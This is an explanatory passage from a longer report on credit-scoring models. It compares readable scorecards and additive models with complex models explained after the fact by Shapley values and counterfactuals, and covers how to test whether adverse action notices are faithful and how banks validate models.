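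This argument is strongest against explainers that imitate a model. Other methods, such as Shapley values, calculate each feature's contribution by running the model itself, and whether they are faithful to it has to be tested. An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. A list of four principal reasons leaves out most of the calculation even when the model is a points scorecard. Rudin replies that an explanation may omit so much that it no longer makes sense. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which Rudin co-wrote, gives an example from credit score notifications. A customer might read that she is doing a great job of keeping her credit use low, and also that having fewer than five open accounts makes her look riskier. She cannot tell whether to borrow more or less. With a scorecard, she could look up how many points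 each step would add or subtract.

Rudin also makes practical arguments. A lender that adds an explainer has to find the faults in two models instead of one. Complicated models often need more inputs, and staff can mistype any of them. COMPAS needs more than 130, so if staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. An opaque score is also hard to combine with facts from outside the database. An underwriter who is shown a signed job offer can see from a scorecard that it counts only current income and decide how much weight to give the offer, but with an opaque model she would have to guess.

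Rudin's proposals are less absolute than her paper's title. One would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. She counts a secret formula as opaque, however simple it is. A weaker proposal would only require firms to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. She thinks change will require policy, because companies that charge for individual predictions could lose their profits if a readable model replaced theirs.

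Both proposals depend on how often readable models match complex ones in accuracy. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data made up of meaningful columns, such as income or missed payments. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Her team gained more by reading the results and correcting errors in the data.

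### How readable models work

To build a scorecard, a developer divides each factor into bands and compares how many past borrowers who repaid, and how many who defaulted, fall into each band. The standard measure is the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(share of repayers in the band / share of defaulters in the band)

Suppose 10% of repayers and 30% of defaulters used more than four-fifths of their available credit. The weight of that band is ln(0.10/0.30), or −1.10. If 40% of repayers and 20% of defaulters used less than a third, the weight of that band is ln(0.40/0.20), or 0.69. Logistic regression then gives each factor a coefficient that adjusts for its overlap with the others, and the developer rescales the result into points. If the coefficient is 1 and 20 points represent a doubling of the odds of repayment, borrowers in the lower band score 52 points more than those in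 the higher band.

In a scorecard, a band of values earns every applicant the same points. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that using 85% of one's available credit has the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year-old file with no missed payments as in a two-year-old file with recent missed payments.

A generalised additive model replaces each weight in logistic regression with a curve:

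log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a curve that the developer can print and inspect. The curve for credit use could show higher risk at both very light and very heavy use. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes a popular version, the explainable boosting machine. It fits a small decision tree to one factor, moves on to the next factor to reduce the remaining error, and cycles through all the factors up to ten thousand times. It then adds up each factor's trees to make one curve. To score an applicant, the lender reads one value off each curve and adds the values together. The developer can also add a term for a pair of factors, for example to make a missed payment count for less on a card that the customer rarely uses.

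A monotonic constraint makes the estimated risk move in only one direction as a factor increases, so that, for example, risk never falls as missed payments rise. Chen and colleagues build the constraint from steps that can only add risk. One of their factors is an outside credit score, where higher is safer, and the steps ensure that a worse score never lowers the estimated risk. Their model starts at −1.094 and adds 0.768 if the score is below 81, 0.595 if it is below 76, 0.748 if it is below 71 and 0.782 if it is below 64. An applicant with a score of 73 gets −1.094 + 0.768 + 0.595 = 0.269, while one with a score of 33 gets all four additions and ends at 1.799.

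Developers can put the same constraint on gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together hundreds of small decision trees. They then know which direction each constrained factor moves the output, but they still cannot follow the whole calculation, so the result is not an interpretable model as defined here. Rudin uses "interpretable" more broadly, for a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones.

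### Why a scorecard still needs a reference point

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 160 points, and one applicant scores 115. The lender can measure her shortfall on each factor against the maximum or against the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Shortfall from maximum | Average | Shortfall from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 30 | 75 | 45 | 65 | 35 |
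| Credit utilisation | 20 | 60 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Age of accounts | 15 | 40 | 25 | 35 | 20 |
| Income | 50 | 50 | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| Total | 115 | 225 | 110 | 175 | 60 |

Late payments are the first reason whether the lender uses the maximum or the average as its benchmark. With the maximum, utilisation comes second and account age third, and with the average that order is reversed. If the lender lists only two reasons, its choice of benchmark decides whether the applicant learns about her utilisation, which she could reduce within months by paying off a card, or the age of her accounts, which she can increase only by waiting.

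Neither list shows her what would get the loan approved. She needs 45 more points. A perfect payment record would bring her to 160, exactly enough for approval, but perfect utilisation would bring her only to 155.

A scorecard shows how the lender reached 115, but someone has to choose a reference point before anyone can rank the reasons. The same is true of complex models, and the choice can change even the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated a refused applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available credit. The delinquency contributed most to her shortfall when she was compared with a broad group of applicants who had narrowly passed, but her card borrowing contributed most when the comparison group was passing applicants whose delinquency histories were closer to hers and who used 27% of their credit on average. With a readable model, an applicant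 or a court can redo the ranking by hand and see how much it depends on the reference point.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, working with Google and several universities, ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Contestants received about 10,000 real applications for home equity credit lines, with 23 facts about each applicant, and had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The organisers expected contestants to submit a complex model with an explanation attached. A team from Duke University that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead.

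Chen and colleagues sorted the 23 facts into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. A small additive model estimates risk from each group, and a weighted sum combines the ten estimates. The team reports an AUC of 0.806 for the combined model, compared with 0.800 for XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, on the same banded data. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

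The bands made more difference than the choice of model. On the original data, XGBoost scored 0.782 and logistic regression 0.771, but with the bands logistic regression rose to 0.801. This supports Rudin's view that preparing the data well removes most of the gap between simple and complex models. However, XGBoost can find its own cut-points, so its weak result on the original data may mean that the team tuned it poorly. The gap of 0.006 is also much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.025 across the ten test samples, so the safe conclusion is that the models tied. About half of these borrowers defaulted, far more than in an ordinary loan book.

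FICO drew nearly the opposite lesson, announcing that the winning entries, from IBM, Duke and New York University, had "demonstrated that complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable". The judges had tested how useful each explanation was to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and how long the explanation took to read. Duke did not take first place, but FICO gave it a separate recognition award.

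### The accuracy gap in recent comparisons

Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 disagree about the cost of readability, partly because they use different data and different readable models.

| Comparison | Data | Readable model (AUC) | XGBoost (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | Loans on Lending Club, an American online lending platform | Logistic regression 0.665; additive model 0.674 | 0.669 |
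| Kanziga and colleagues | Taiwanese credit cards | Logistic regression 0.719 | 0.775 |
| Kanziga and colleagues | East African survey | Logistic regression 0.854 | 0.873 |

Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones, as a lender would have to. The additive model scored slightly better than the others, although they did not tune any of the models heavily. All three scores are low, which suggests that the data contained little more that a complex model could have used.

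*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for complex models. On the Taiwanese data, XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.056. The paper also cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which combinations of many models typically gained 0.03 to 0.05. However, an additive model with curves might have closed part of the gap with XGBoost.

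Monotonic constraints seem to reduce predictive performance only slightly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared gradient-boosted trees with and without them on five public datasets, using three software libraries. The constraints lowered AUC by about 0.1% on Lending Club, 1.1% on the Taiwanese cards and 2.4% on a set of Polish company bankruptcies, where they covered 41 of 64 factors. The squared error of the Polish models' probability estimates rose more, by about 13%, which would matter to a lender that uses those estimates to set prices. Because the models were too complex to read even with the constraints, Koklev's figures measure the effect of making factors move predictions in a sensible direction, not the effect of making models fully readable.

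AUC does not translate directly into money, but a rough calculation can convert it into defaults and approvals. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the lender approves 7,000 of them whichever model it uses, and the scores of repayers and defaulters follow bell curves of equal width. With the Taiwanese default rate of 22%, the lender would have about 1,020 defaults using logistic regression and 860 using XGBoost. Or it could use XGBoost to approve about 960 more people while keeping the default rate among its borrowers the same as with logistic regression. On Lending Club, where 20% defaulted, switching to XGBoost would prevent about 8 defaults or allow about 90 more approvals.

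### Objections to a readable-only rule

Avoiding eight defaults per 10,000 applications is a small gain, but for a lender with five million applications a year it adds up to 4,000 fewer defaults. At $10,000 per default, the lender would save $40 million. Banks may also be able to hold less capital against their loans. Schwartz and colleagues cite earlier research that put the possible reduction in required capital at 12.4% to 17%.

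A lender may be able to get the same financial gain without an opaque model. On the Lending Club data, the additive model beat XGBoost, so the lender could have had the whole gain from a readable model. *Stop comparing spells*, an article about medical models, argues more generally that an apparent trade-off between performance and readability often reflects too little investment in readable alternatives. If a material performance gap remains after a serious attempt to close it, Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models would not apply, because the ban covers only cases where a readable model performs equally well.

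Complex models may help applicants with thin credit files, whom conventional scores miss, because they can combine many weak signals, such as phone records and the repayment of tiny loans. Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise in which a logistic regression makes the main estimate and gradient-boosted trees correct it. On the East African data, this hybrid scored 0.869, close to XGBoost's 0.873. But it predicted whether someone had a bank account, so the result does not show that more people with thin files would receive loans and repay them.

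They also measured how much of each estimate came from the readable part. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to be in the group where the opaque correction mattered most, and people with no more than primary education were 32 points more likely than those with secondary schooling. The formula probably exaggerates this pattern, because it tends to give a low readable share to anyone whose logistic estimate is low. Still, a lender that uses a complex model to reach excluded applicants may give those applicants its weakest explanations. It could instead try the new data in an additive model to see how much of the benefit comes from the data alone.

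A model with hundreds of simple terms is readable only in principle. Rudin herself cites the old estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. Terms that combine two factors are especially easy to misread. In one of Schwartz and colleagues' models, such a term showed higher risk for people with high incomes and small loans than for people with low incomes and large loans, although the separate curves for income and loan size both ran in the expected direction. These terms could be left out with little loss, since adding up to nine of them improved the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies defaulters, by at most 0.4%. Ten of the model's more than 80 factors gave almost the full accuracy.

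Short models can also mislead readers. *No silver bullet* argues that people who read explanations off decision trees by hand often include conditions that made no difference. A tree might refuse an applicant after checking that her income is low, her accounts are new and she has missed two payments, even though the two missed payments alone would have led to refusal. Software can quickly find a correct explanation of a tree's decision that includes no unnecessary conditions. So readable models may still need software to explain them, but its explanations can be exactly right, which Rudin argues is impossible for an imitation of a complex model.

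**Language models that read documents.** A small business may support its application with accounts, contracts and letters, which a scorecard cannot read. Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to data already arranged in meaningful columns. A lender can keep part of the benefit of a readable model by having a language model extract facts, such as monthly revenue, and pass them to a scorecard. An employee or the applicant can then check each fact against the document. This approach fails if the language model supplies a judgement, such as a mark out of ten for the business plan. The scorecard would show how many points the mark earned, but nobody could say with confidence how the language model arrived at it. When evidence calls for judgement, the lender has to leave it out, have a person assess it or accept some opacity.

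### A comparison that would settle the accuracy dispute

Public datasets cannot settle the dispute, because most are small, old or already stripped of the data that complex models are supposed to exploit. A better test would use a large lender's full application records, including those of people with little credit history. Two teams with the same data, time and budget would each build the best model they could, one additive and one complex. The additive model would be limited to a fixed number of terms to keep it readable. Both teams would train their models on earlier years and test them on later ones, preferably including a recession.

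Sudjianto and Burakov note that a lender usually sees repayment only on the accounts it opened. Modelling past records therefore cannot show whether the people it refused would have paid. To find out, the lender would have to approve a random sample of the applicants on whom the readable and unreadable models disagree, keep those loans small, and follow them for about two years. It could then count the extra approvals, defaults and losses under each model, with separate figures for applicants with little credit history. Before starting, the lender should state how large a difference would justify using the unreadable model.

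## The case for explaining complex models after the fact

If the complex model does better in such a comparison, a lender that adopts it must still give each refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. Many lenders believe a post-hoc explanation can supply those reasons. FinRegLab broadly agrees, provided the lender chooses its explanation method carefully and tests it.

### The lenders' argument

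The main attraction of complex models is accuracy, and supporters expect the largest gains among people who lack conventional credit scores. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that almost 30% of Black and Hispanic adults in the United States lacked enough credit history for the most widely used scores, compared with about 16% of white and Asian-American adults. FinRegLab has since cited a lower figure for adults as a whole, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

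A simple model can also push complexity into other parts of the process. Lenders often add policy rules to cover patterns that a logistic regression cannot represent, and FinRegLab expects machine learning to make some of these rules unnecessary. A refusal based on a logistic regression and a set of rules may be no easier to follow than one based on a single complex model.

Some firms early on tried explainers that imitate a model. FinRegLab accepts Rudin's objection to these explainers and says that lenders should not use them for adverse action notices. Lenders now prefer methods that run the complex model itself on altered versions of the applicant's record and measure how the output changes.

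Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) claims that science and law both support the company's method of producing reasons, and cites its own experiment as proof. Zest AI sells lending models, so this is weak evidence until outsiders repeat the experiment. *Unlocking the Black Box* (2025) argues that two popular tools, SHAP and LIME, can make complex credit models as explainable as simpler ones. It proposes rating explainability on five dimensions, including consistency and complexity. A high rating means little unless the explanations accurately describe how the model works.

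### Dividing a score with Shapley values

SHAP is an open-source library that estimates Shapley values. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the calculation in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In lending, the members are the model's inputs, or features, and the amount to divide is the gap between the applicant's predicted risk and that of a reference point.

A credit model might use two features, credit utilisation and length of credit history. It predicts a 5% chance of default for someone with low utilisation and a long history, 8% with high utilisation alone, 7% with a short history alone, and 20% with both problems. If a refused applicant has both problems and the reference point is someone with neither, the gap between their predictions is 15 percentage points. The Shapley calculation adds the problems one at a time, in each possible order, and averages how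 much each one raises the prediction.

| Order | Utilisation adds | Short history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 8 − 5 = 3 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Short history first | 20 − 7 = 13 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| Average | 8 | 7 |

On its own, utilisation adds 3 points and short history adds 2. Together they add a further 10, which the calculation splits equally between them. Utilisation therefore accounts for 8 of the 15 points and short history for 7.

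For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference point's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which those in S come before j and the rest come after it. With two features, each fraction is 1/2.

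The number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Six features need 64 runs of the model for each reference point, and 20 features need more than a million, so software uses shortcuts. FinRegLab reports that lenders with gradient-boosted trees often use a version of SHAP designed for trees, while those with neural networks tend to use a related method called integrated gradients.

LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for slightly altered versions of one applicant's record. The simple model still imitates the complex model, but only for records similar to that applicant's.

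### What would have changed the decision

Now suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. With normal utilisation, the applicant's risk would have been 7% and the lender would have approved her. With a longer history, it would have been 8% and the lender would also have approved her. Each of these statements is a counterfactual explanation.

Fixing only her utilisation would cut the applicant's risk by 13 points, from 20% to 7%, because the extra risk from having both problems would disappear as well. If she saw only the Shapley values, which give utilisation 8 points, she could easily expect her risk to fall only to 12%, still too high for a loan. Fixing only her history would remove 12 points. These two effects add up to 25 points, more than the whole gap, because each includes the same 10 points of joint risk. Shapley values have to add up to the gap, so they split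 the joint risk between the two problems.

The Shapley values measure how much each feature contributed to the difference between this applicant and the reference point, which helps a lender rank the principal reasons. The counterfactual explanation identifies what would have had to differ for the lender to approve her, which is more useful if she plans to apply again.

Counterfactual explanations also have weaknesses. They depend on the cut-off. If it were 6%, neither change alone would be enough for approval, although the Shapley values would still be 8 and 7. A counterfactual may also be impractical, since the applicant cannot quickly lengthen her credit history. With dozens of features, many different combinations of changes might lead to approval, and the lender has to choose which to mention.

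Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a case in which testing one fix at a time is misleading. Suppose either of two problems alone raises an applicant's risk to 20%, and having both raises it no further. If an applicant with both fixes only one, the risk stays at 20%, so a test of single changes would suggest that neither problem mattered. The Shapley calculation attributes 7.5 percentage points of the increase in risk to each.

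### From contributions to a printed notice

A lender may have to reduce several hundred Shapley values to four or five reasons, and the choices it makes at each step can affect what the applicant reads.

The lender first chooses the reference point. Many SHAP tools default to a random sample of the people in the development data. FinRegLab reports that many lenders use approved applicants instead, because the notice has to explain a refusal, while others use all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues favour applicants close to the cut-off. They discuss a method from researchers at Wells Fargo that allows several reference points. The Wells Fargo example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Few borrowers are that strong on everything, so a comparison with this profile may list shortcomings that many approved applicants share.

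Next, the lender groups related features. In FinRegLab's example, a refused applicant's eight largest Shapley values fall into four groups.

| Reason on the notice | Features behind it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Too many recent delinquencies on credit card accounts | Bank card and store card delinquencies, each over 30 and 90 days | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.7 |
| Credit utilisation too high | Utilisation today and its six-month average | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
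| Unsecured balances too high | Total outstanding unsecured credit | 0.1 |
| Recent bankruptcies | Bankruptcies in the last five years | 0.1 |

If related features were not grouped, a notice with four reasons would list card delinquencies four times and omit the applicant's utilisation, balances and bankruptcy. But if the groups are too broad, a phrase such as "poor credit history" could cover almost anything. FinRegLab says that correlation alone does not justify combining two features.

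FinRegLab's framework adds up the Shapley values in each group, on the grounds that the sum keeps its meaning. But Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this sum does not generally equal the Shapley value the group would receive if the calculation treated it as a single unit. Suppose two measures of delinquency and one of utilisation add 6 units of risk, but only when all three are adverse. Each receives 2, so delinquency totals 4. If the calculation treats delinquency as one unit, delinquency and utilisation receive 3 each. A separate problem worth 3.5 would rank behind delinquency under the first method but ahead of it under the second.

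The lender then assigns each group a reason code, which is a standard phrase for the notice. With rare exceptions, each feature belongs to only one code. The wording is hardest to get right when risk does not rise or fall steadily with a feature, because any direction stated on the notice has to be correct. If a model predicts higher risk at very low credit use, "credit usage too high" would be false for someone who hardly borrows. Developers look for such patterns by plotting predicted risk against each feature. They can then impose a monotonic constraint or create separate features for very low and very high credit use.

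### The FinRegLab and Stanford tests

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) examined whether the available tools could support this process. The two Stanford economists worked with FinRegLab and first published their results in April 2022. They tested tools from seven companies (Arthur AI, H2O.ai, Fiddler AI, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI), as well as SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Permutation importance is an open-source method that shuffles one feature's values among applicants and measures how much the model's accuracy falls.

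The researchers applied the tools to several types of credit model and judged them on fidelity, consistency and usability. To measure fidelity, they altered the features a tool had identified as important and checked how far and in which direction the applicant's score moved. If the tool had picked the right features, the score should have moved substantially.

Only some tools reliably identified the features that mattered for individual applicants. Many SHAP-based tools did well. No tool was best at every regulatory task, and results depended on how well the tool suited the model and how carefully the researchers applied it. The companies took part in the research, and its funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard centre. The study is therefore good evidence that explanation tools vary in quality, but it does not show that a lender using SHAP will produce accurate notices.

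FinRegLab's April 2026 framework turns the fidelity test into a routine that lenders can run on their own notices. The lender takes one reason from a refused applicant's notice and randomly picks one of the best applicants in the sample. For every feature behind that reason, it replaces the refused applicant's value with the strong applicant's, then scores the altered record. The score should improve and the reason should fall in rank. The lender repeats this with several strong applicants and averages the results, then does the same for the other reasons and other refused applicants.

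For the applicant in the table, replacing her card delinquencies reduces their contribution from 0.7 to zero. Utilisation's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.23, and utilisation becomes the first reason on the notice.

This part of the test is fairly easy to pass, because copying almost anything from an excellent applicant will improve a weak record. In a second, more demanding check, the lender makes the same substitutions in features tied to reasons the notice did not list, and confirms that they improve the score by less. FinRegLab acknowledges that even this is not perfect ground truth, since the same underlying risk may show up in several features. The altered records may also be unrealistic, because they combine parts of two people's credit histories.

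### Conflicting measures of faithfulness

Shanklin and colleagues compared eight published measures of faithfulness and sorted them into three families. The first checks whether the contributions predict how the score changes when the inputs change. The second checks whether altering the features named in an explanation moves the score, which is the idea behind the FinRegLab and Stanford tests. The third checks whether the named features are enough to produce the result by themselves, or whether the result stays the same when the other features change.

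The researchers prove that measures from different families can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example of a refused applicant shows why this matters for notices. A short history and high utilisation together raise her log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up risk, by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in her record. The Shapley calculation gives 2 each to short history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries.

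Applying three measures to this applicant gives different verdicts on which pair of reasons is best.

| Reasons on the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Fall in log-odds after removing these problems | Rise in log-odds from these problems alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Utilisation and short history | 4 | 4 | 4 |

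Delinquency and inquiries rank highest as a pair, both by the sum of their Shapley values and by the rise they cause alone. But utilisation and delinquency are the best pair to remove, because removing utilisation also removes its joint effect with short history.

The choice could harm the applicant, because if the credit bureau had recorded her utilisation wrongly, nothing on the notice would prompt her to check it. Correcting her utilisation alone would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. FinRegLab's second check would reveal the problem, since correcting an omitted factor would improve her score more than correcting a listed one. The lender would still have to decide whether to change the notice.

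Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no measure is right for every purpose, and that a lender should justify its choice of measure by what the explanation is for. Regulation B does not settle that choice, because it does not specify how to divide a joint effect. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not estimate how often real notices leave out a factor like this. A notice with four reasons would have included all four of this applicant's problems, so the difficulty arises mainly for people with more problems than the notice has room for.

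### When methods disagree about the same applicant

Critics ask why an applicant should believe either of two reasonable methods if they give her different reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov provide some of the best recent evidence on how often this happens. They generated five sets of 300,000 artificial credit records from a known formula for the risk of default, and trained gradient-boosted trees on part of each set. They then calculated the leading reason for 400 refused applicants per set and repeated the process with one element changed.

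| What changed | Refused applicants whose leading reason changed |
|---|---|
| The group of passing applicants used as the reference point | 32% |
| The fitted model, replaced by the true risk formula | 7% |
| The software, LightGBM in place of XGBoost | 3–5% |
| The software, CatBoost in place of XGBoost | 4–6% |

Both reference groups consisted of applicants who had narrowly passed. One was selected at random, and the other contained those most similar to the refused applicant, as measured by the model's trees. The choice of group changed the leading reason given for a refusal far more often than errors in the model did.

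The applicant in this simulation whose leading reason switched from delinquency to card borrowing is an extreme case. Card borrowing lowered her log-odds by 0.07 in one comparison and raised them by 1.14 in the other. In the comparison with the random group, the second-largest reason was the age of her accounts, although the oldest was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately designed the formula so that a long history could count against people with high utilisation. A notice listing "length of credit history" would have been faithful to the model, but she would probably have thought it was a mistake.

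These figures come from artificial data, so the share could be higher or lower for a real lender. The researchers also analysed 9,443 real home equity applications from FICO, but they used their own approval rule and had no actual notices to compare.

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can reply that the methods often disagree because they measure different things. An applicant may differ from most people who were narrowly approved in her delinquencies, but differ from those with similar delinquencies in her card borrowing. Both explanations can be true, and the scorecard example showed that a readable model has the same problem. A lender can deal with much of this problem by fixing the reference point in advance and recording the reason for the choice.

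This reply is convincing about honest disagreement but leaves the lender with a lot of discretion. The lender could try several reference points and keep the one that produces the least awkward reasons, and an applicant who receives only the notice would never know. More generally, a firm that controls both a model and its explanations can produce explanations that misrepresent the model.

### Overlapping inputs

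Credit features often overlap. Suppose two features in a model record the same missed payment. If a tester removes either one, the other still carries the information, so each may seem unimportant. The Shapley calculation may split the missed payment's effect between them, and each share may be too small to appear on the notice. Grouping the two features before ranking the reasons fixes this.

It is harder to choose a replacement value for a feature that the calculation leaves out. One approach uses the reference point's value. Another, which statisticians call observational, averages over the values among people who resemble the applicant in other respects. The observational approach can credit a feature that has no effect of its own.

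Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation shows how large this effect can be. They measured how much information instalment debt carried about default, averaging over all the orders in which inputs can be added, as in the Shapley calculation. For a perfectly accurate model, an observational calculation on probabilities would give the same answer. Among refused applicants, the average was 0.129, and it fell only to 0.116 when they removed instalment debt from the formula that determined who defaulted. Instalment debt still carried information about default because people under financial stress tended to have more of it.

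A notice based on the observational approach could therefore cite a factor the model never used, which Regulation B forbids. Direct substitution is safer for notices, but it can create impossible records, such as one with a high card balance, a low limit and low utilisation. The lender can prevent this by replacing all three together, as Sudjianto and Burakov do.

### Explanations written by language models

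A language model can turn a list of reason codes into a clear and polite paragraph. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) examines a more ambitious role, in which the language model itself explains the credit model.

The objection is that a language model can write a convincing explanation of a refusal without any information about how the credit model reached it. Given an application with a low income and two missed payments, it will probably mention both, since lenders often refuse people for those reasons, even if the credit model relied mainly on the age of the applicant's accounts. The problem remains if the language model made the decision itself. When the lender asks why, the model generates more text, which may not describe what produced the decision.

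For now, the objection has limited relevance to bank lending. FinRegLab left generative AI out of its framework because banks do not widely use it for credit underwriting, as they are concerned that they could not manage the risks.

A lender can avoid most of the danger by using the language model only to word the reasons for a decision. Another method calculates those reasons, and the lender checks that the finished text includes all of them and adds none. If a language model makes the decision, the lender can test its explanation by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the case. If the explanation is low income, but a higher income makes no difference and a new postcode leads to approval, the explanation is false. The lender should run each version of the case several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

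### Testing whether a notice is faithful

A faithful notice names factors that counted heavily in the decision and leaves out none that counted more. To test whether its notices are faithful, the lender must first write down its reference point, its groups of features, the number of reasons it prints and the measure it uses to rank them. Otherwise it could adjust these choices until the notices passed.

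The next step is to run the whole process on artificial applications with a known risk formula, as Sudjianto and Burakov did. The formula should include joint effects, duplicate features and at least one feature that has no effect of its own. Because the tester knows what determined each score, she can check whether the printed reasons are right, and a process that gets them wrong should not be used in real lending.

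An independent tester would then draw a random sample of perhaps 1,000 real refusals and obtain the exact model version and data used for each one. For every reason on a notice, she would replace the applicant's relevant values with those of several people who were narrowly approved. They are a better comparison than the strongest applicants because the test is meant to find what separated a refusal from an approval. She would do the same for every reason left off the notice, and for pairs of reasons, because single changes miss cases in which either of two problems is enough for a refusal. A notice would fail if changing the values for an omitted reason lowered the predicted risk more than changing those for a listed one, by a margin set in advance.

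The tester should also repeat the analysis with another defensible reference point and report how often the leading reason changes. If it changes for a third of applicants, as in the simulation, the lender should either justify its choice of reference point or list the leading reasons from both comparisons.

Finally, the lender should show the notices to ordinary readers and ask what they would check in their credit reports. FinRegLab reports that such testing is rare. Even when a notice names the right factor, its wording may lead people to check the wrong entry and miss the error that led to the denial.

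## The case for testing results rather than explanations

A loan denial notice can accurately state why a model rejected an applicant even when the decision was bad. Suppose a model rejects people who hardly use their credit cards, although such people repay reliably. A notice citing "low use of available credit" would pass every test of faithfulness to the model, but the lender would still be turning away good customers. Finding the error requires comparing the model's forecasts with borrowers' actual repayment.

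Supporters of outcome testing would judge a lender by how accurate its model's forecasts are, whether they stay accurate, and whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Medicine offers a precedent, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The same tests work on a points scorecard and a neural network, and they cover applicants who never ask for an explanation.

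### Justifying a decision instead of describing a calculation

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, also doubts the value of technical explanations, but wants legal justification to replace them. He argues that methods such as SHAP and LIME mainly serve developers. An applicant who learns that her age contributed 40% towards a refusal still has no argument to put to the bank. Górski calls this kind of compliance a regulatory fiction, because the bank has formally explained its decision, but the applicant is no better able to contest it.

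Górski's alternative, "justifiable AI", rests on the difference between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, apply the law and reason her way to a result, but she isn't expected to describe the neurons that fired while she was deciding. If she relied on an expert witness, she cannot just write that the expert decided. Górski wants the same from a bank that relies on a credit score. A justification might state that an applicant's debt payments take 48% of her income, that the bank's limit is 40%, and that past borrowers above the limit defaulted twice as often as those below it. The applicant could then dispute the 48%, or argue that the limit should not apply to her.

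Górski claims that laypeople cannot use technical explanations. Part of his evidence comes from studies of lawyers, including his own, in which software highlighted the passages that had influenced its classification of a text. The lawyers found this alien to the way they work. This evidence is suggestive, but a lawyer reading highlighted text is in a very different position from a borrower reading a refusal.

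More seriously, a bank could write a sound justification for a decision its model based on something else. If the model had relied on the applicant's postcode, the paragraph about her debt payments would be just as convincing. American law guards against this by requiring lenders to disclose the factors they actually used. Górski does not propose outcome tests, but his standard would need them, because somebody has to check that borrowers above the 40% limit default twice as often.

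### How a bank validates a model

The main American guidance on such checks is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The guidance divides model validation into three parts and calls for independent experts to challenge the work throughout.

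The validator first assesses the model's conceptual soundness by studying the data, the assumptions and the developer's own tests for reasons the model might fail on future applicants. For instance, American defaults were unusually low in 2021 because of government relief, so a model built on that year's loans would probably forecast too few defaults in an ordinary year. Some complex models have no underlying theory to assess. For these, the guidance accepts interpretability measures or a comparison with other models, so explanation tools are still useful for validation even if no applicant sees their output.

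Outcomes analysis is the guidance's term for comparing a model's forecasts with actual outcomes. For example, a lender that made 8,000 loans two years ago might sort them by the risk its model predicted.

| Forecast risk of default | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 62 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 98 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 142 | 14.2% |
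| All loans | 8,000 | 300 | 302 | 3.8% |

The total is almost exactly right, but the model overestimates the risk of the safest borrowers and underestimates the risk of the riskiest. If the lender sets interest rates from these forecasts, the safest borrowers pay too much. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if defaults were independent, the number in the 10% band would have a standard deviation of about 9.5, and the lender had 42 more than expected. But defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so a validator would also check whether the local economy had worsened.

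The model still ranks the three bands in the right order, so its AUC could be high. A validator has to check the ranking and the level of risk separately.

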